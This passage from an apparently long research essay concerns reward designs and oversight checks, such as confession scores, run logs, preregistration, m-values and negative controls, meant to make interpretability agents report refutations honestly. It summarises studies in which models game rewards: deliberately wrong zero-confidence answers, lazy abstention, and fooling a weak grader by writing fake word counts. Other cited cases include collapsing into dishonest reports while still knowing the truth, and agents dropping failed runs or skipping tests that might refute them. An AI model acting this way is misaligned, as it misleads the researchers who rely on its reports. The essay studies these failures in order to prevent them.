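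Some of the necessary tools already exist. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a system that explains SAE features and can also work directly on individual neurons, without an SAE. In a transformer with sparse weights, it recovered neurons that earlier researchers had identified by hand. The same agent could therefore study features and neurons in one model and use each to predict the same changes in the model's output. The comparison has to use predictions about the output because a labelling score applies only to the feature or neuron being labelled.

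The sceptics would be right if agents kept receiving tasks in which every failure leads to another attempt within the same framework. Barez's agenda emphasises testing, but it could work this way. If a correction fails, the system searches for more components. If it has side effects, the system reconsiders what the component does. If the unwanted behaviour returns in another form, the system makes a broader change. The system doesn't question its choice of units at any of these steps, although Barez writes elsewhere in the agenda that the limits of SAEs "may require rethinking the basis of computation in latent space".

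Current tasks are closer to what the sceptics describe. How much they delay the discovery of a wrong decomposition depends on how it is wrong. If dictionaries were useless for most concepts, even agents forced to pick a feature would score so badly that someone would ask why. If the error resembles the circle of months, the labels and reconstructions would look fine, and agents could keep getting good scores for years unless someone asked them to test a rival decomposition.

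## Rewards that make a true refutation pay

An agent rewarded only for producing an explanation has little reason to look for evidence against it, as the earlier payoff model showed. Four changes to the reward could help. A research team could reward the agent for accurately predicting experimental results, give it credit for a justified report that no explanation fits, reward a second agent for finding refutations, or reward honestly reporting failures separately from the task.

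All four are still proposals for training interpretability agents. The training experiments described below used question answering, mathematics, logic puzzles, code and writing tasks. The closest example in interpretability is InterpAgent, the system in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, which uses parts of two of these designs to choose between hypotheses.

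### Forecasts of experiments the agent has not seen

In this design, the agent submits its explanation before someone else chooses the interventions that will test it. For each one, such as ablating a head on sentences with three names, the agent states a probability $p$ that a specified effect will occur. The outcome $y$ is 1 if the effect occurs and 0 if it doesn't. A scoring rule turns the forecast and the outcome into a reward, and the rule is proper if stating one's true belief earns the most on average. The Brier reward is proper:

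$$R = 1 - (p - y)^2$$

If the true chance of the effect is $t$, the average reward is

$$1 - t(1 - t) - (p - t)^2$$

Suppose an agent has claimed that a head copies names, but ablating the head would have the predicted effect in only 30% of new tests. If the agent forecasts a 30% chance of the effect in each test, its average reward is 0.79. If it forecasts 90%, as it might to defend its claim, the average falls to 0.43. The agent could still write a confident report, so readers would need to see its forecasts beside its explanation.

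The term $t(1 - t)$ depends on the question, not the forecast. An honest forecaster earns 0.75 when the effect has a 50% chance of occurring and 0.99 when it has a 1% chance. If the agent chooses the questions, it can raise its reward by asking easy ones, such as whether a cat feature will stay inactive on a text about tax. Even if someone else chooses them, the agent can choose to study a head that does nothing, for which "no effect" will nearly always be the right forecast.

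One remedy is to pay only for improvement over a reference forecast $b$:

$$(b - y)^2 - (p - y)^2$$

An honest forecast then earns $(b - t)^2$ on average, where $b$ is the reference forecast and $t$ is the true chance. Let the reference be the forecast implied by the published label. If the label implies 0.9 and the true chance is 0.3, the agent earns 0.36 on average. If the label is right, the agent earns nothing. The reward is therefore largest where the published label is most wrong. Someone other than the agent has to supply the reference, because the agent could otherwise write a bad one and be rewarded for beating it.

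The closest experiments asked models to forecast whether their own answers were right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, paid 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracted the squared error of the model's stated confidence. A model that has a chance $t$ of being right, and states it, earns on average

$$t - t(1 - t) = t^2$$

so it gains by being accurate as well as by being honest. The researchers trained a model on questions that require two paragraphs of evidence, after removing one or both paragraphs from most of them. The gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 0.37 after ordinary training and 0.03 with the new reward, while accuracy was about the same (63.0% and 62.1%). On six other datasets the gap was 0.21, better than the 0.46 from ordinary training but much worse than on the original task. An agent might likewise become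 well calibrated about the features it trained on and less so about others.

The balance between rewarding correctness and rewarding calibration matters a great deal. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) rewarded one model for calibration alone. Its accuracy on easy maths problems was 0.03%, compared with 95.4% for a model rewarded for correct answers. Under a calibration-only reward, a model can earn full reward by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, because that answer is perfectly calibrated.

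They also tried keeping the reward for correctness and doubling the calibration term. The average reward for an honest attempt then becomes $t(2t - 1)$, which is negative when $t$ is below one half, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence still gets zero. Some answers were just "Unknown", and on one dataset accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as expected from this calculation.

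An interpretability agent could do the same by arbitrarily labelling a feature "volcanoes" and correctly forecasting that every test of the label will fail. The reward for a good explanation must be large enough that the agent gains more by looking for one.

### Credit for finding no explanation

Earlier sections described tasks that gave agents no way to report that nothing fits. Allowing that answer is easy, but its reward has to be high enough to compete with guessing and low enough that the agent keeps trying.

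*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. On a set of factual questions, this training cut wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4% and raised correct answers from 48.8% to 56.6% for a model with access to retrieved documents. Rewarding only correct answers produced slightly more of them (60.3%) but about twice as many wrong ones (39.5%).

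*TIAR* (2026) shows that under this reward, a model with a chance $t$ of being right gets $2t - 1$ on average by answering, so it does better to abstain when $t$ is below 0.5. If the reward for abstaining is $a$ instead of zero, the threshold moves to $(1 + a)/2$. A team that wanted labels only from agents at least 80% sure of them would set $a$ to 0.6.

The danger is lazy abstention, in which a model gives up on questions it could learn to answer. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model with the +1, 0 and −1 rewards. It abstained on 53.6% of questions and answered 34.9% correctly, compared with 56.3% correct when trained for correctness alone. A Qwen model trained with the +1, 0 and −1 rewards abstained on 83.0% and answered 11.9% correctly.

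Gao and colleagues attribute this to the early stages of training. The training method, GRPO, samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Many early groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so the abstentions score higher and the model learns to abstain before it learns to answer. Wei and colleagues reported less abstention with the same kinds of model and the same rewards, so the severity seems to depend on other details of training.

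Gao and colleagues' remedy is to reward abstention only if every sampled attempt at the question fails. If any attempt succeeds, abstaining scores the same as a wrong answer. Combined with a first training stage that mostly rewards correct answers, this rule raised the Llama model's correct answers to 42.7% and lowered its abstentions to 40.6%.

An interpretability team could have eight agents study the same feature and credit "no explanation found" only if none of them found an explanation that passed the team's tests. But failure by all eight would not show that no explanation exists. If each had an independent 10% chance of finding a correct one, all eight would fail 43% of the time. The tests would also need to be strict, because if one agent's overly broad label passed, the other seven would lose credit for a correct null result.

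A heavy penalty for errors can also cause lazy abstention. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a small model that solved about 70% of the maths problems it answered. It kept answering when the penalty for a wrong answer was about 3 points but almost stopped when the penalty was about 9 (both figures are calculated from the paper's reported thresholds). A large penalty for false explanations, which would deter misreporting in the payoff model, could therefore produce agents that rarely explain anything.

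Models do not always learn the easiest way to earn a reward. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), admitting uncertainty earned as much as a correct answer, so a model could have earned the maximum reward by never answering. The model still answered questions, and its accuracy on those it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2% on one dataset. The paper suggests that keeping the good answers and abstaining on the rest was the smallest change in behaviour that earned the full reward.

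InterpAgent allows a partial version of the null answer. It tests each hypothesis about a feature on 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 matched texts that should not, then ranks the hypotheses on seven measures. If hypotheses with different meanings score about equally well, it reports them all and flags the feature as having several meanings. For one feature, "coding snippets and equations" scored close to "terms related to medical research and methodologies". A near-tie could also mean that neither hypothesis fits, because the ranking only compares them with each other. If the flag earned a reward, an agent could get it by writing two equally mediocre hypotheses.

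### Paying a second agent to refute

An agent trying to get its own explanation accepted is a poor choice to attack it. Fa and Culjak propose that every claim an agent makes from existing data should come with evidence of a serious attempt to refute it. They argue that if agents can produce analyses with almost no effort, they can produce refutation attempts just as easily, so there is less excuse for leaving them out. Authors would submit runnable analyses, and reviewers would use agents to attack the main claim.

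Fa and Culjak point to POPPER, a system that runs sequences of falsification tests and limits how often a false hypothesis passes. An agent rewarded for refuting explanations would also need a limit on how often it rejects true ones. In interpretability, such an agent could run new interventions on the model, while POPPER works only with existing databases.

Their proposal sets a standard for evidence but does not include a reward for refutations. Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments with code come closer to testing such a reward. They gave a model short Python programs, half of which had a bug. The model could declare a program correct and receive a fixed reward $u$ without any check. Or it could declare the program buggy and supply an input on which it failed, which earned $r$ if the input exposed a bug. Similarly, no finite set of tests can prove an explanation of a feature, but a single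 text can count against it.

If the model's counterexamples work a fraction $s$ of the time, then looking for one in a buggy program pays better than calling it correct when

$$s\,r > u$$

One coding model began with $s = 0.735$, so $r$ had to be at least 36% larger than $u$. Across code, logic puzzles and maths, no run above this threshold ended with honesty collapsed, while most runs well below it did. For a refuter that succeeds one time in five, $r$ would have to be more than five times $u$. Giving the same reward for every refutation would therefore favour easy ones and could discourage the search for difficult ones.

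Rewarding counterexamples only after confirming them also improved the model's skill. In the logic puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov compared this with giving rewards at random, at the model's initial success rate. Below the threshold, five of nine runs with confirmation recovered from an early fall in honesty and ended at least 60% honest, while all nine with random rewards collapsed. Confirmation raised the success rate from 0.77 to about 0.86 in some runs, enough to make honest reporting the more rewarding choice. The models that collapsed had stopped reporting the truth but still represented it, since a probe fitted before training could still tell the two kinds of puzzle apart with an AUC of at least 0.92.

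Setting the reward too high caused a different failure. When the average reward for seeking a counterexample was three times $u$, the two coding models recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct, down from 80% and 74%. At twice $u$, the figures were 79% and 78%. False alarms were never rewarded, but training on the buggy programs made the models more likely to call any program buggy. Each figure comes from one run, so the safe range is uncertain, but a team that rewards refutations should also count how many true explanations the refuter rejects.

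A refutation can be confirmed and still be unimportant. On "Copycat killer", the rejected "cat" feature from *SAEScientist-Bench* had an activation of 44.00, and its replacement had one of only 1.27. If any activation on a text without a cat counted as a refutation, a refuter would get the same reward for the 1.27 as for the 44.00. It could also submit 50 variations on "copycat" and be rewarded for each one.

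A minimum effect size removes the weakest of these. Suppose a counterexample counts only if it activates the feature at least half as strongly as a typical correct example. The activation of 44.00 qualifies at 134% and the activation of 1.27 fails at 4%, using each feature's response to the sentence about a sleeping cat as the typical example. InterpAgent applies a similar filter when it searches for features, because a large sample can make a negligible difference statistically significant. With 500 texts in each of two groups, a difference of about an eighth of a standard deviation is enough to reach significance.

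The filter does not deal with repetition or with strong responses to very rare texts. To address both, the team could reward general rules instead of single texts. For example, the refuter would claim that the feature responds to words containing "cat" whatever they mean. Someone else would then write 20 new texts that fit the rule. If enough of them activated the feature strongly, the refuter would be rewarded once for the rule, so fifty variations on "copycat" would earn only one reward.

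Agents that write explanations could respond by making them too vague to refute, such as "various kinds of text". Rewarding those agents when their explanations help predict experimental results would counter this, since vague explanations give little help with prediction.

### Honesty reports with their own reward

The three designs above change the agent's reward for its findings. Another option is to leave that reward unchanged and ask the agent for a separate account of what went wrong. In OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), the model completes a task and then writes a "confession", which lists the instructions it should have followed, whether it followed each one, and any doubts. A second model scores the confession for honesty and completeness. That score does not affect the reward for the task, so a model that cheated and admits it keeps any reward it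 got by cheating.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the chance that the model disobeyed an instruction and then failed to confess was 4.4%. That figure covers all answers, including those in which the model obeyed, so the share of failures it didn't confess to could be much higher. If it had disobeyed in 20% of answers, for example, it would have failed to confess to 22% of its failures.

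The model that scores confessions can be fooled too, but *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that honesty will usually still be the easier way to score well. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a coding task and a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so it does better to cheat. It can then easily show how it cheated, so if the scorer accepts an honest confession more than half the time, confessing scores better than trying to fool the scorer too.

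OpenAI tested this with a weak grader for both the task and the confession. In one task, the model had to write sentences with exact word counts, and it learned to write the required count after each sentence whether or not the sentence matched it. The grader caught fewer of these failures as training went on, but the confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly all of the failures.

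Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to report clearly that it had failed an objective, where it had often reported being unsure before. That could reflect greater honesty or just more thorough reporting. Results appeared to get worse on one test that gave the model a reason to answer badly on purpose, but most of the apparent misses were borderline cases in which the model reported its wrong answers without giving the motive.

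An interpretability agent's confession could list every result that counts against its explanation. This would help most when the agent had recognised a contrary result and left it out. GLM-5.2 described a strong response from a patient without symptoms as negligible, and it might have repeated that judgement in a confession. OpenAI found that nearly all missed confessions came from ambiguous instructions or from mistakes the model had not noticed.

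When training doesn't reward disclosure, whether a model admits failure can depend on chance. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small model 20 times on arithmetic puzzles, rewarding only correct solutions. Its success rate varied little, from 34.0% to 49.0%, but the share of failures it admitted ranged from 25.7% to 90.3%. Even changing how the computer grouped the calculations, which affected only rounding, could change that share greatly. A research team could therefore retrain an agent, see the same score on its tasks and not notice that it had stopped admitting failures.

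Feng and colleagues also trained the model to use a polite phrase. Without a rule for when to use it, the model included the phrase in anywhere from none to 90% of its answers, depending on the run. When a marker in the prompt determined its use, the model followed the rule perfectly at the end of training in 19 of 20 runs. An explicit requirement to report contrary results might also make reporting more consistent, though learning to use a phrase is much easier than learning to assess evidence.

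Confessions can also be false. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), researchers asked models about hidden behaviours trained into them. Confession rates varied greatly with the behaviour and the wording of the question, and a control model with no such behaviour also gave a specific and sinister confession. An agent that earned credit for every admitted flaw could invent contrary results, so the scorer would have to check each one against the experiments.

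### Why it can be safer not to look

Rewarding an agent for honesty about known results can give it a reason to avoid tests that might refute its explanation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an accepted explanation earns a reward of 1 and a reported refutation earns 0.2. Someone reading the logs always catches an agent that hides a known refutation, and the agent then loses 2. The agent is considering a test that has a 50% chance of refuting its explanation, and nobody else will run that test. If it runs the test and reports the result honestly, its expected reward is 0.6. If it skips the test and the explanation is accepted, it earns 1.

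If the agent runs the test, it earns 1 or 0.2 with equal chance, an average of 0.6. If it doesn't, it earns 1 and has no result to conceal. Before the penalty, the agent could have run the test and ignored an unwelcome result, so testing would have taken only effort. With the penalty, testing also lowers its average reward by 0.4.

Let $h$ be the chance that the test refutes the explanation, $r$ the payment for a reported refutation and $c$ the cost of the test. If the agent also receives $g$ for running the test, then running it pays when

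$$g > h(1 - r) + c$$

The penalty does not appear in this condition, so once the penalty is large enough to stop the agent hiding results, increasing it further does not encourage the search. Raising $r$ from 0.2 to 0.8 reduces the required reward from $0.4 + c$ to $0.1 + c$.

A flat reward for every test would encourage tests that cannot fail, such as checking a cat feature on a text about tax. The reward should instead rise with $h$. If $g = h$, the agent's net gain from a test is $hr - c$, which is largest for the test most likely to refute its explanation. The agent would gain by exaggerating $h$, so someone else should estimate it, perhaps other agents who receive the Brier reward for their forecasts.

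Rewarding confessions separately removes one reason to hide a refutation, because admitting it does not reduce the reward for the task. But it gives the agent no reason to run a test that might refute its explanation, and an agent that never looked for a counterexample can truthfully report that it knows of none. The confession form could ask which tests might have refuted the explanation and whether the agent ran them, but Barak and colleagues warn that a model may confess only to what someone thought to ask about.

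None of these studies measured the trap directly, but Feng and colleagues found that models solving a grid puzzle rarely checked their answers or reported failure until training included examples of checking. A reward only for honesty about known failures would seldom have applied to those models, because they rarely looked for failures.

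## Records and controls that reveal missing refutations

No reward guarantees that an agent will look for contrary evidence and report it, so research teams also need checks that don't depend on the reward. They can log everything the agent does, commit to the main tests before it sees results, and give it cases where they know there is nothing to explain.

Agents seldom add controls on their own. *TruthInsightBench* (2026) gave four coding agents 40 open-ended problems from ten sciences, with real data and no stated answer. A language model scored their claims and could give null results as much credit as positive ones. The agents earned about 35 of 45 points for evidence that a reader can trace, but only about 2 of 15 for testing claims against controls. All four ran on the same underlying model, so agents built on another might do better.

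### Plans and logs for a circuit study

A run log is most useful if the agent can't edit it. The software that runs the experiments should write it, with an entry for every run, including those that crashed. For a circuit study, each entry should include the model version, circuit components, dataset, ablation type, metric, random seed and result. The plan fixes all of these except the result in advance, along with the threshold the circuit has to reach. The table shows an invented study of the Mary-and-John circuit.

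| | Plan | Log | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 500 new sentences | 500 in runs 1–9, 200 in runs 10–12 | 200 sentences |
| Ablation | Cut connections | Connections in runs 1–4, whole heads in runs 5–12 | Whole heads |
| Metric | Share of the logit difference kept | Same in every run | Same |
| Threshold | 80–120% | Not applicable | 80–120% |
| Result | One main run | 58% in run 1, as planned; 41–86% in the others | 86%, from run 12 |

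A reader who compares the plan with the log will notice that the ablation changed after run 4. Comparing the log with the report shows that the agent left out 11 of its 12 runs, including the planned one, which the circuit failed. This is an unreported refutation even though the 86% is accurate. The agent may have had a good reason to change the ablation, but its report should give both results and the reason. The reader also has to check the log against the code, because some agents have claimed ablations that their code did not contain.

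MechEvalAgent checks the final version of the plan, which the agent may have revised, so the reader needs a time-stamped copy of the first version.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) offers a template for behavioural experiments on language models, and much of it would also suit research agents. The template requires exact model versions, full prompts, rules for discarding responses and a history of pilot tests. Researchers can let early results change the design if they write the rule beforehand. For example, a circuit plan might specify that the agent will use simpler sentences if the full model gets fewer than 90% right. If the plan includes a robustness check across five ablations, the report has to give all five results.

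Vaccaro uses a simulation of anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number mentioned beforehand, to show what such a plan guards against. The measured effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative across 2,430 versions of the experiment.

Vaccaro argues that low cost makes it easy to search through many versions of an experiment unnoticed, in reply to researchers who see little point in registering one that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. It's harder to prevent an agent from running the whole study before writing the plan. Vaccaro asks researchers to disclose their pilot tests and attest that they haven't begun collecting data, but concedes that dishonest ones can lie. A team has more control over its agent than a journal has over a researcher, and can withhold the test sentences until the agent has filed its plan.

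Logs also help automated auditors, as Luo and colleagues' results on hidden selection showed. Across all four kinds of fault they tested, their auditor was right 51% of the time when given only the paper and 74% when also given the logs and code. It still wrongly flagged 30% of sound projects. If 10 projects in 100 had a fault, it would flag about 8 of those and 27 of the 90 sound ones, so a person would have to check about 35 projects to find 8 faulty ones. The auditor ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, and a current model might do better.

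A reviewer who reads an agent's logs can find any refutation the agent didn't report and any result it misread. Comparing the logs with a written plan can also reveal tests the agent skipped, but not tests that nobody thought of. Storing logs usually costs little compared with running the experiments. The main burden is the time people spend writing plans and reading logs.

### Acceptance before the results

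A preregistered plan keeps a failed test visible but does not make the result easier to publish. Registered reports address both problems by splitting peer review into two stages, as *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) explains. Reviewers first assess the question and the plan, and may ask for changes. Once they accept the plan, the journal guarantees publication whatever the results, provided the researchers carry it out.

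In the earlier payoff model, this raises $r$, the reward for a refutation, to 1, the same as for an accepted explanation. Misreporting then has no advantage, even if reviewers catch no false explanations. The agent's developers might still prefer a positive result for other reasons, such as citations.

Machine learning has tried registered reports on a small scale. According to *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023), workshops at NeurIPS in 2020 and 2021 reviewed and accepted papers before the experiments were run. The same paper describes registered reports as harder to organise than simple preregistration, which needs only a third party to time-stamp a document. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-Driven Research* (2023) reports that *ACM Transactions on Recommender Systems* allows preregistration and publishes reproduction studies. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's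 Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) recommends registered reports partly because early criticism is valuable when experiments require expensive computing.

Registered reports can catch both kinds of lost refutation. Reviewers can add a test that the agent would have skipped, such as one on sentences with three names, and the guarantee of publication removes one reason to hide the outcome. But researchers have to wait for reviewers before running experiments that an agent might finish in an afternoon. Few journals would review a plan for one feature's label, but a single plan could cover a random sample of 500 features, apply the same tests to each, and commit the researchers to publishing the failure rate.

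### How extreme the reported result is

An agent can also honestly report the only analysis it ran and still have chosen an unusually flattering one. To detect this, Miao and colleagues propose the m-value, the chance that a plausible analysis path through the same data would give a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. An analysis path is a complete set of choices leading from the data to a result. A p-value instead describes how the result could vary with new data under the same analysis.

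Let $t_0$ be the reported result and $T(A)$ the result of path $A$. The standard, two-sided version is

$$m = 2\min\bigl(\Pr[T(A) \le t_0],\ \Pr[T(A) \ge t_0]\bigr)$$

The factor of 2 allows for extreme results in either direction. If only one direction matters, $m$ is just the probability on that side.

Miao and colleagues estimate these probabilities with a method called Agentic Bootstrap. As in their experiment on opposing beliefs, agents with assigned views analyse the data, and software logs every analysis they try. Agentic Bootstrap adds agents with no stated view. A second model removes analyses with major errors, and the remaining results represent the full range of plausible paths. For the question about immigration and welfare, 60 runs produced over 6,000 analyses, of which 4,392 passed review. The whole set cost about $100.

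The researchers then calculated m-values for 897 analyses by 42 human teams. Of these, 13.5% were below 0.05 and 1.8% were below 0.01, compared with the 5% and 1% expected if the teams had drawn their analyses at random from the agents' set. The excess is consistent with selective reporting, but about a fifth of the human analyses used a type of statistical model that no agent had tried. Some human results may therefore look extreme only because the agents' search was too narrow. An expert who chooses a rare but better method can also get a low m-value.

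Suppose an agent reports a score of 0.92 for how closely its circuit matches the full model, where 1 is perfect. Other agents log 200 defensible paths for running the test, and 6 of them score 0.92 or higher. Only high scores favour the circuit, so the one-sided value applies and $m = 6/200 = 0.03$ (the two-sided value would be 0.06). Even if the 200 paths were independent, the true value of $m$ could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.06. Paths from the same agent tend to be similar, which makes the estimate even less precise.

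Biased sampling can distort the m-value without changing any individual result. Suppose that 50 of the 200 paths used a lenient type of ablation and produced all 6 of the matching scores. If the agents had used that ablation in 150 paths, about 18 would have matched, raising the m-value to 0.09 and making the reported score look less unusual. If they had used it in only 10 paths, the m-value would have fallen to about 0.006.

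The sampling agents might all remember a famous circuit's original paper and copy its ablation, which could cause this kind of bias. If the agent under investigation copied it too, its result would look typical. Miao and colleagues rebuilt their set of analyses with Codex instead of Claude Code, and the two sets agreed on whether $m$ was below 0.05 for 93% of the human results. Different models can still share a bias, so someone with no stake in the circuit should decide beforehand which ablations to sample and how often.

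A low m-value can mean that the agent left out contrary results or never ran certain tests, and a reader needs the log to tell which. The m-value won't reveal either problem if every sampled path omits the same important test. The $100 covered all the claims about immigration and welfare, but each circuit would need its own set of analyses, and ablations on a large model could cost much more.

### Cases with nothing to explain

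Negative controls measure how often an agent explains something that isn't there. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2-Codex on 11 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question that the agent answered on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). They also gave it copies of the datasets with each column shuffled separately, which destroyed any relationship between the columns. The agent analysed each version 100 times, with changes that should not affect the answer, such as irrelevant extra columns or a user who stated a belief.

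For five datasets, the agent's average answer was reliably above 50 and its answers differed clearly from those for the shuffled data. For another five, the average was below 50. For the remaining dataset, the average was 55.8, a mild yes, but the answers overlapped too much with those for the shuffled data to pass the researchers' test. Someone who ran the agent once might have received a confident yes with little support in the data.

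An interpretability team could build similar cases in several ways:

| Control | How to build it | Correct finding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Give each feature another feature's label | The label is wrong | Some swapped labels may fit by chance |
| Untrained network | Give the model random weights | Training did not produce a circuit | Some features can still have accurate labels |
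| Planted false feature | Have the measuring tool return random but repeatable strengths | No label fits | The agent may notice that the feature is artificial |

An untrained network has learned nothing, so an agent that reports a learned circuit for sarcasm in one is wrong. The agent may still be right when it labels a feature there, as Heap and colleagues' study showed.

Suppose that agents explain 30% of planted false features and 70% of real ones, and that they explain every real feature that has a clear meaning. Then about 57 of every 100 real features must have a clear meaning, because $57 + 0.3 \times 43 \approx 70$. The other 13 of the 70 explanations are for features without one. This assumes that agents explain real features with no clear meaning as often as they explain planted ones.

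*Phantom Evidence* (2026) warns that a control has to go through the whole analysis, including any selection. Suppose a label for a planted feature has a 5% chance of passing its test. If an agent writes ten labels and keeps the best, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%, assuming the labels are independent. A team that tested only one label per planted feature would record a false-explanation rate of 5% instead of 40%.

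Controls can also be too easy to beat. *When AI Does Science* (2025) used random sets of genes to check three radiation biology claims made by KOSMOS, an AI research system. One claim was well supported, one was plausible but unproven, and one was false. The comparison treated genes as interchangeable, although genes in the same biological pathway are related. Using random attention heads as a control for a circuit has a similar drawback, so a team should at least match them to the circuit's heads by number and layer.

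If an agent proposes an explanation for a negative control, it has either missed a refutation or failed to report one, and the team can use its log to tell which. Controls therefore reveal both failures, but only as an overall rate, so the team can't use them to identify which explanations of real features are false. The team also needs cases with a known correct explanation, because otherwise an agent that always finds nothing would get a perfect score. With both kinds of case, the team can estimate the two sides of the earlier comparison, $o_-r_-$ for contrary results and $o_+r_+$ for supporting ones.

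Rewolinski and colleagues' design needs 200 runs per question. Hiding controls among ordinary tasks would take less computing. If one task in ten were a control, the controls would add about 11% to the computing needed.

### Testing one explanation until it fails

A team often has to test an explanation more than once to judge it. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces POPPER, a system that runs such tests in sequence. One agent works out a testable consequence of a hypothesis and designs an experiment, and another runs the experiment and returns a p-value. If the agents could repeat this until one test succeeded, they would confirm many false hypotheses.

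POPPER prevents this by turning each p-value into an e-value, a number that averages at most 1 when the null hypothesis (that there is no effect) is true:

$$e = \kappa\,p^{\kappa - 1}, \qquad 0 < \kappa < 1$$

The system multiplies the e-values and accepts the hypothesis when the product reaches $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the tolerated error rate. For $\alpha = 0.1$, the product has to reach 10. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance of ever reaching 10 is at most 10%, even if the agents decide after each test whether to continue. This guarantee holds only if the p-values are valid, the tests follow from the hypothesis, and the agent chooses each test before seeing the data for it.

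In one example, POPPER tested whether the gene ZAP70 regulates production of interleukin-2, a protein involved in immune responses. The first test gave $p = 1$ and an e-value of 0.5. The second gave $p = 0.0088$ and raised the product of the e-values to 2.67. The third failed to run, and the fourth gave $p = 0.00047$, which brought the product to 30.78 and confirmed the hypothesis.

On three sets of shuffled data, POPPER wrongly accepted 8.2–10.3% of hypotheses, close to its 10% limit. On the original data, it accepted 58–64% of true hypotheses. When Huang and colleagues combined the p-values with an older method that does not account for optional stopping, the rate of wrong acceptances rose to 17–31%. Nine biologists and bioinformaticians did about as well as POPPER but took 9.7 times as long, though the sample was small.

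The error control also depends on the underlying model. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, POPPER wrongly accepted 78% of the false hypotheses in one set. Among the failures Huang and colleagues analysed, the most common causes were misinterpreted p-values (35.9%) and ineffective tests (28.1%). Fa and Culjak point to a false positive in which an agent could see a genetic association in one type of white blood cell and infer regulation that wasn't there.

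POPPER's tests try to falsify the null hypothesis, so they limit false confirmations rather than missed refutations. If the product of the tests' e-values stays below 10, the hypothesis may be false or the tests too weak. POPPER failed to confirm roughly 40% of the true hypotheses.

An interpretability team could reverse the roles and make the explanation the hypothesis to reject. Suppose a label implies that a feature is active on at least 90% of Portuguese texts. The team draws texts at random from an agreed collection and starts with a product of 1. It multiplies the product by 4 whenever the feature is inactive and by $2/3$ whenever it is active. These factors compare the claimed rate of 90% with a rival rate of 60%. If the claim is true, the average factor is at most

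$$0.9 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 0.1 \times 4 = 1$$

so the chance of ever reaching 20 is no more than 5%. If the feature is inactive on four of the first ten texts, the product is $4^4 \times (2/3)^6 \approx 22.5$. The team can then reject the label and stop.

This reversed test can catch refutations an agent would otherwise miss, and it limits how often the team rejects a correct label. It catches unreported refutations only if the product goes into the log after every text. Ten measurements of a feature take little compute, but each step in a circuit test could require many ablations. Someone also has to decide which texts the explanation should cover, because a test on Portuguese texts alone would not reveal that the feature also responds to English descriptions of Portuguese.
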